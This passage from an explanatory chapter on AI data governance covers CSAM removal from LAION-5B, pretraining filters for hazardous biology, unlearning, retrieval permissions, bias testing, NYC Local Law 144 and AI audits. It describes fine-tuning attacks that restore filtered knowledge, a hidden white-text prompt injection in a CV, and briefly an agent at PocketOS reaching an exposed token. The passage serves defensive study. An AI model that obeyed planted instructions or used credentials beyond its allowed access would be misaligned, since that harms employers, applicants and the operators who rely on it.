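Some material should not be in a training set at all. The non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with captions, for research. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began after an outside party reported problematic content to his group at Stanford and said it could not get anyone to act.

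Without viewing the images, the researchers mainly compared their digital fingerprints, or hashes, with databases of known abuse material. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA can also match a resized copy. Thiel added machine-learning classifiers and searches for similar images, which found new candidates that outside parties then verified. 404 Media reported 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally validated.

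That is about one validated link in 5.8 million. A random check of a million links would most likely have found none, so spot checks are close to useless for material this rare. The filters LAION applied before release had also missed these links.

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It removed 2,236 links after comparing the dataset with hash lists from Thiel and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION could do this without opening any suspect link because it already had hashes of the images (LAION, 2024). It had computed them in early 2023 to keep false images out, prompted by a study of how attackers might poison such datasets. The hashes were a form of provenance record, and nobody had planned to use them for this removal.

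LAION calls its count of 2,236 links an upper bound and suspects that many of them were already dead. The bound applies only to material its partners knew about. LAION matched exact hashes, which would miss altered copies of known images and any images not on the lists.

It concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough, and recommended hash lists to anyone building a dataset from the web. It still used filters, and the less restrictive of its two new versions also leaves out about 65 million links that both a classifier and a keyword filter marked as suspicious. That is roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash.

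Cleaning the LAION-5B list did not change the models already trained on it. According to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), the Stanford report had recommended withdrawing those models where feasible, and the company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

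Removing every abuse image from the dataset might not have been enough either. Fortune (2023) reported that, before this discovery, researchers thought image generators made abuse images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children. Thiel's study showed that some had trained on abuse images directly, but it did not rule out that models could also make them by combining legal images. Developers need to remove the illegal images regardless, since possessing them is itself a harm, but they also need other controls on what the model produces.

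### Filtering hazardous text before training

Text about dangerous biology is a different problem because most of it is legal and much of it is useful. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether removing such text from the training data keeps a model from learning what it contains. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The team varied how it filtered the data across the models.

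The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. In the second, a small classifier judged the flagged documents in context. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. When the team used the classifier in the final phase, it cleared nearly half of the flagged documents, which suggests that a keyword list alone can discard a lot of acceptable science.

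The team measured dangerous knowledge by proxy, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, against 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

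O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models further (fine-tuning them) on that subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, while earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred steps. The researchers acknowledge that the whole attack still took little computing power, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, but suggest that good text on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to obtain than computing power.

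Filtering did not stop models from answering well when the team put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An attacker who already has the right documents may therefore not need to fine-tune the model. If those documents are easy to find, the attacker could also read them without the model, so filtering seems most valuable for knowledge that is scattered or hard to obtain.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work well on general tendencies. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for behaviour that needs no special knowledge.

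Later work points to possible improvements. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected by filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites research by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold at the size of today's leading systems.

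Deciding what to remove from training data is harder than removing it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and benign science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures, so keywords cannot separate them. It proposes leaving the hazardous sentences in the data with a special marker, and teaching the model to refuse unless the marker is present. That could suit a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but anyone with a downloaded copy might add the marker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. *Position* (2026) warns that the same methods can also remove political facts or viewpoints, so developers have reason to disclose what they filter and who chose the criteria.

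### Retention and unlearning

Retention rules limit how long an organisation keeps data. They prevent theft and disclosure of old records, because nobody can steal or disclose a record once every copy is deleted. A usable rule specifies the event that starts the retention period, such as the end of a job application, and covers backups, logs and search indexes as well as the main database.

Deleting a record from the training set does not remove what a trained model has already learned from it, and retraining without the record can be very expensive. Unlearning methods try to remove that knowledge from the trained model instead. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject while preserving its processing of other text.

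The evidence on unlearning is mostly discouraging. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking performed about as well as filtering before anyone tampered with the model. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from using dangerous passages supplied in the prompt. But the protection faded quickly when they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models' scores did not change. A deployer that adapts a model to its own harmless documents could therefore undo the unlearning by accident. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection against several attacks, but no combination withstood fine-tuning on the dangerous subject followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

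One explanation is that training a model after its main training tends to suppress a capability without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back. Glarou and Jaggi likewise found that unlearning at this later stage offered less protection than filtering.

These experiments concern whole subjects, and removing one person's data from a model is a different task. A company asked to erase someone's data can delete the database entry and the logs, but it has no comparably reliable way to show that a trained model no longer retains the data. The European Commission has proposed a GDPR change that would provide a legal ground for sensitive data in AI systems where removal is not feasible, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. It is safer to keep personal records out of training and have the system look them up when needed, because deleting a record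 then takes effect immediately.

### What a running system may read

An AI system that looks up records can also reveal them to people who shouldn't see them. In a typical retrieval system, software divides documents into passages and stores them in a searchable index. When a user asks a question, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. If an administrator built the index from every file in the company, an intern who asks about pay might get an answer based on the directors' contracts.

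The remedy is to attach each document's access rights to its passages and check them against the user's rights before any passage enters the prompt. Instructing the model to keep salaries secret is much weaker, because the figures are already in the prompt and the model may still hint at them. Access rights can also cover hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company running a filtered model could let only trusted users connect it to a restricted database.

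Read limits could also have kept PocketOS's agent away from the token, but they cover only part of what an agent can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They note that access control governs only the data. For example, an accounts agent needs to read supplier records, and it can still pay the wrong supplier when the records are accurate and its read permissions are correct.

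## Testing for bias before deployment

A system can still treat groups differently even when its data is good and its read permissions are tight. To check, a tester runs the system on many cases and compares the results across groups. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in the choices made before and after it.

Suppose an employer wants to use a tool that scores CVs from 0 to 100. A bias test of the tool has eight steps:

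1. Fix the decision and the threshold, for example that a score of 70 or more earns an interview. A tool can treat groups alike at one threshold and unequally at another.
2. Choose the groups to compare, including combinations such as Black women.
3. Choose the measure, such as selection rates or error rates.
4. Gather data like those the tool will handle in real use.
5. Compute the measure for each group.
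6. Test whether chance could explain the gap.
7. Decide whether to release the tool, change it or drop it.
8. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the threshold or the kind of people who apply.

The employer should settle the first three steps, and the largest gap it will accept, before it looks at any results. Otherwise it can try one measure after another until the tool passes.

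Whether a model passes a bias test can depend entirely on which groups are compared. Gao and colleagues tested thirteen of the models they studied for gender bias as well as racial bias. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, the largest gender gap of the thirteen. It had no significant racial gap, so an employer that tested only for race would have passed it.

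Testing for race and sex separately can miss gaps between combinations of the two, because those gaps can cancel out. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the tool selects 40 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 White men and 40 White women. The selection rate is 30% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for White applicants, yet the tool selects Black women half as often as Black men.

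Testers usually choose between past applications and fictitious ones. Past applications resemble real use, but many employers never recorded the applicants' race or sex. Fictitious pairs that differ only in the name avoid that problem and isolate the effect of the name, but they miss indirect effects because nothing else varies. If a tool marks down career breaks, and more women than men have them, a test with identical careers in each pair will not detect the resulting gap between them. Past applications would reveal the gap, but the tester would then have to work out how much of it comes from the tool and how much from real differences in qualifications.

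### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 180 of 600 men and 84 of 400 women score 70 or more, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. The rule is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate. A ratio below 0.80 does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a higher ratio does not rule it out.

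One weakness is that the ratio depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In a field experiment in Boston and Chicago that Gao and colleagues cite, White-coded names received 50% more callbacks than Black-coded ones. Callbacks were rare, so the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points, but the ratio was 0.67. Gao and colleagues measured a 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, which would break the rule only if the model called back fewer than 10.6% of the White-coded names.

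The ratio also changes if the tester counts rejections instead of acceptances. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82 and the tool passes. But it rejects 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, which is ten times the rate. For a benefit that almost everyone receives, the rejection rates are more informative.

### Could the gap be chance?

The four-fifths rule ignores the number of people tested, so the tester also needs a significance test. For two selection rates r₁ and r₂, from groups of n₁ and n₂ people, a common one is:

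z = (r₁ − r₂) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here r is the selection rate for both groups together. The denominator is the typical size of a gap that chance would produce if the tool treated the groups alike, and z is the actual gap divided by that typical size. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, 5% of the time.

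For the 600 men and 400 women, r is 26.4% and the typical chance gap is 2.85 points, so the actual nine-point gap gives a z of about 3.2. With 18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women, the ratio is slightly worse at 0.67, but z is only about 1.1. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. The counts in the last two rows below come from an invented example of a bias audit in the rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The z values are new calculations.

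| Comparison | Selected | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, large sample | 84 of 400 and 180 of 600 | 0.70 | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Women and men, small sample | 8 of 40 and 18 of 60 | 0.67 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| Black and White applicants | 170 of 390 and 412 of 797 | 0.84 | 2.6 | No | Yes |
| Native American or Alaska Native women and White men | 7 of 17 and 215 of 412 | 0.79 | 0.9 | Yes | No |

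In the example, the selection rate for Black applicants passes the four-fifths rule, although the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The rate for Native American women fails it, but selecting one more of the seventeen would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

A non-significant result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 24%, exactly on the four-fifths line. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a tester needs about 860 people in each group. In a very large sample, even a trivial gap becomes significant, so the tester should look at the size of the gap as well as z.

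Paired tests need a different formula, McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the two candidates received different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the White-coded name in 953 pairs and the Black-coded name in 443, so the statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443), or about 186. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Testers who make many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. They should expect about one false alarm in twenty independent comparisons at the 5% level, even if there is no real bias. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their fourteen models, the racial gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant.

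### Why error measures conflict

Selection rates do not show whether the decisions were right. To check that, the tester needs to know the correct answer in each case and compare errors by group. There are several reasonable ways to compare errors, and they can give opposite results.

Take a system that flags benefit claims for investigation. Four quantities describe its performance for a group:

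- The base rate, p, is the share of claims that really need investigation.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged claims that really need it.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of claims needing investigation that the system misses.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of sound claims that the system wrongly flags.

Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, so a flag means the same thing for everyone and the system misses the same share of problem claims. The groups differ only in their base rates, 0.5 and 0.3. For 1,000 claims from each group, the numbers are:

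| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that need investigation | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (70% of those) | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged (30% of all flags) | 150 | 90 |
| Sound claims | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 = 0.13 |

An honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The general relationship follows from the same steps:

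FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, except in trivial cases such as a system that never flags a sound claim. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 120 more sound claims in group B, which would raise that group's rate to 0.30. But half of the flags in group B would then be mistakes, and nobody in group A would be better off.

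The tester has to choose a measure of bias according to who suffers from each kind of error. A false positive in a fraud check puts an honest person under investigation, while a false negative in hiring turns away someone who could have done the job. The tester also has to check the base rates, because they come from labels. If caseworkers had looked harder for mistakes in one group's claims, that group's recorded base rate would be too high.

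### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its Smart Check model more thoroughly than most cities test theirs. The model gave each welfare application a risk score based on fifteen facts about the applicant, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators could ask for bank statements and visit people at home. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

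Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the results, which the journalists calculated from group totals supplied by the city. For the first version of the model, the measures disagreed:

| Share of people | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
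| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and better on the last. The figures imply base rates of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, which helps explain why the measures conflict. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly.

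It tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. On the chosen measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers' existing process.

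The developers then changed the weight of each example in the training data. Among past cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not needed it, they did the opposite. This nearly removed the nationality gap in mistaken flags. It also widened the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else, a gap the city had not tried to correct.

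The city used the corrected model on real applications from June to August 2023, and the bias came back in another form. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that were justified barely improved. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

A threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real use, which likely explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in normal practice. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since a three-month pilot gives limited numbers for each group. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

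When base rates differ, an imperfect system can't satisfy every measure of bias, but a bad system can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. The more useful lesson for a deployer is to keep testing after launch. Amsterdam found the new bias because it kept measuring, whereas Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test its own welfare model for bias.

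### Language models that screen applicants

Repeat testing matters at least as much for language models, because suppliers replace them often. Gao and colleagues found that the direction of the racial gap varied even among OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. Bias may also vary with model size. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap but favoured women.

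A fair test compares the model with the people it would replace. Gao and colleagues modelled their experiment on a study that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo was slightly worse than those companies' recruiters, and several newer models had smaller gaps than the recruiters.

These results apply to a narrow task. The jobs were entry-level, and each model assessed one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's newer models. An employer that lets a model reason at length, or uses it to rank a hundred applicants, needs a new test. A test of a ranking tool should examine who makes the shortlist, because small differences in score can have a large effect near the top.

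The wording of a test also affects how much bias it finds. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the language of job postings and tested six downloadable models as both recruiters and job-seekers. The main cause of bias was a label stating the person's demographic group. Real CVs seldom contain such a label, so a test that uses one may exaggerate the bias that real applicants would face. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) likewise argues that the design of a test can affect a model's decisions about as much as demographic bias does.

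Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose a test that scores the vocabulary of the job posting, gives the model applicants from different groups, and flags any impact ratio below 0.80. A deployer could add its own check by repeating the test with several reasonable prompts. If the gap between groups changes direction with the prompt, one result is not enough to support a release.

### What a pass leaves open

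Passing a bias test means that one version of a system, on one set of cases and at one threshold, showed no gap larger than the chosen limit between the groups tested. A system can pass and still work badly. A tool that picked applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1.00 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates.

Passing a bias test also does not show that the tool is right about a particular person. If it misreads a foreign degree and rejects a qualified engineer, equal selection rates do not help her, so she needs somebody to review her application.

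Safety is also separate from bias. An applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a CV, telling the model to recommend them. A test with ordinary CVs would not reveal whether the model obeys such an instruction, or whether the tool discloses one applicant's details to another.

If the employer later turns the tool into an agent that can send rejection emails and delete old applications, the test does not cover those actions either.

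### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was an early test of whether a law can make employers check for bias. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021. It was due to take effect in January 2023, but enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

The law covers software that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation for hiring or promotion in the city. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The law therefore does not apply when an employer treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors.

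An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.
- It must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must let them ask for an alternative process, though the law does not say that the employer has to agree.

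The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The data can come from several employers that use the same tool, so the overall ratio may be good even if the ratio at a particular company is poor. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the seventeen Native American women in the city's example. According to American Legal Publishing's text of the rules, the published summary must include a justification for any such exclusion.

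For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss disparities in who is actually selected. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 16 men and 4 women. The ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 1.00, but the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

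The law also sets no pass mark. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to DCWP's guidance, employers do not have to act on the result. A company can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it may be liable under discrimination law. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

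Few employers published anything. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports some of the reasons a Cornell study gave. Employers had wide discretion to decide whether the law covered them, and many had no data on applicants' race or gender. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that decides its tool is outside the law from one that ignores the law, because neither posts anything. This makes it difficult to say how many employers are breaking the law.

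DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In testimony about a city bill, it said it had not received a significant number and described an "education-first approach". The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP, so the low number of complaints was weak evidence of compliance.

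DCWP reviewed 32 companies whose published bias audits Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same group and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. The violations were not proven, and one company could account for several. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the review could not measure the larger problem of employers that published none.

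DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints and review bias audits more carefully. It would not commit to looking for violations beyond those raised in complaints, studying why complaints were so rare, or fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) changed its general approach to enforcement in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and to create a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that in October, DCWP and two other city agencies declared that a business cannot escape responsibility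 for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm. DCWP now has more capacity to check hiring tools, but its largest case of the year, a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concerned workers' pay.

### State and federal law in the United States

Unlike New York City, Illinois regulates the outcome instead of the test. Since 1 January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation there for an employer to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, whatever the intention. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that employers must tell staff when they use AI for employment decisions, and may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. In mid-2026 the detailed rules on notice were still in draft.

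New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on discriminatory effect. An employer can defend such a tool by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business, and that a less discriminatory method would not work. A published bias audit with a low impact ratio could therefore become evidence against the employer, even though Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on the result. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) also lists new measures in Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey.

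Federal policy has moved the other way. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against discriminatory effects, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI the same year. The laws themselves have not changed, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out, and applicants can still sue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use. The plaintiffs allege discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Local Law 144 does not require a test for age bias, so an audit that complied with it could have missed any bias against older workers.

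## Auditing a system from inside and outside

A bias test measures one thing chosen in advance, such as whether a tool selects men and women at similar rates. An audit can also examine whether that was the right thing to measure and how the organisation responded to the result. How much auditors find depends on which part of the system they examine and what the organisation lets them see.

### The organisation, the model and the application

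*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides audits into three types. A governance audit examines the company that develops a model. A model audit examines the model itself, before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model. The proposal draws on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but the paper does not test it.

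| Type of audit | What the auditor examines | Harms it can reveal | Harms it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Procedures, responsibilities, risk management, records of how the model was made | Weak safeguards against misuse, careless handling of personal data | Unequal treatment and false answers in daily use |
| Model | Performance, robustness, truthfulness, memorised text, training data | Leaks of training data, frequent falsehoods, failures on unusual inputs | Discrimination that depends on the setting |
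| Application | The legality of the purpose, the outputs and their effects on people | Discrimination, poor service for some users, users who trust the system too much | Faults in the developer's own procedures |

Each audit should inform the others. A model audit lists the model's known weaknesses, and the application auditor checks whether the product's builders allowed for them. Records from the product then go back to the model's developer, and the governance auditor checks whether the developer acts on them.

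Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers, but they leave deployers out of governance audits because there are too many of them. This leaves a gap in cases like PocketOS, where the exposed API token was in the company's own files, so an audit of Claude would not have found it. An application audit that ran the agent with its real permissions might have found it, and so might a review of how the firm stored its credentials.

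None of the three kinds of audit can address every harm. A translation system can pass every audit and still put translators out of work. Mökander and colleagues think political and social reform is a better response to that than auditing the technology.

### Who pays, what access and which criteria

The most familiar arrangement is for the developer to choose a private auditor and pay the bill, as companies do with their accountants. An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. Mökander and colleagues list four alternatives:

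- a government agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration
- an industry body funded by its members' fees
- a non-profit organisation that lives on grants and donations
- an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency

A government agency would be more independent of the developer, but it could delay releases, and other countries might not accept its judgement.

Independence is of limited use without access. Auditors may get one or more of four kinds:

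| Access | What the auditor can do with it | A harm it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send inputs and compare the answers | Worse answers for people who write in some dialects |
| Internals | Inspect the training data and the model's parameters | Personal data that the model has memorised |
| Documents and staff | Trace who knew what and who was responsible | A known fault that nobody fixed |
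| Outcome data | Compare the outputs with what later happened to people | A score that underrates one group's needs |

For an agent, the documents should include logs of its actions, since its answers alone don't show what it did.

An audit's criteria matter as much as the auditor's access. An auditor can check fairly objectively whether a company has published a safety plan, but checking whether a model is "truthful" requires a definition and a test. One possible test is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects. Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. They also distinguish an audit from a certificate, which requires a fixed standard and an institution to protect its integrity. A company that advertises an "audited" system may therefore not have met any particular standard.

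The last choice is how often to repeat the audit. Like a bias test, a single audit goes out of date when the system or its users change. Mökander and colleagues therefore want some continuous checking after release. When the company's own staff do this checking, it is post-deployment monitoring, and the auditor's job is to verify that it happens and that somebody responds to the results.

### The health-risk score

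Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to identify the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known audits of an AI system, examined one widely used product.

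The team worked with a large academic hospital that used the product. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the risk score, the insurance data used to calculate it, and the diagnoses, test results and costs that followed. They also knew what the developer had trained the software to predict, which outside auditors rarely know.

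Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score had measured need equally well for both groups, these patients would have been about equally ill. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

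To estimate the effect on who got places, the team simulated a fairer selection. It replaced White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. Black patients' share of automatic selections rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the label the software was trained to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. The developer had left race out of the inputs and chose costs on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. That is true on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

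### Why a test of accuracy would have passed it

An auditor who compared the predictions with patients' actual costs would have found little wrong, because the score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why greater accuracy would not have helped. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. Software that predicts costs perfectly would give a score of $6,000 to both a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Its cost predictions would be correct, but it would rate the sicker patient as no more in need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise argues that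 the model would have passed a conventional validity test.

The four-fifths rule would have been misleading here. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic selections, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. The impact ratio for White patients was therefore about 0.63, which an auditor could have read as a sign of bias against them. An auditor could find the bias against Black patients only by comparing the selections with how ill the patients were.

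### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, each with a different label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
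|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost almost doubled the share of Black patients. The model became somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and somewhat better at finding sick ones.

The hospital's doctors had corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

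The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the developer were working on an improved version for a future release. The 84% reduction was therefore measured on stored data, and does not measure how many more patients later got a place.

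Obermeyer and colleagues took no money from the developer and signed no confidentiality agreement, so the developer could not have stopped them from publishing. They also didn't depend on the developer for access, because a customer held the data. A hospital, bank or employer that has bought a scoring tool may be able to arrange a similar audit from its own records if it knows what the tool predicts and has a better measure to compare the predictions with.

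### What outsiders can learn from queries

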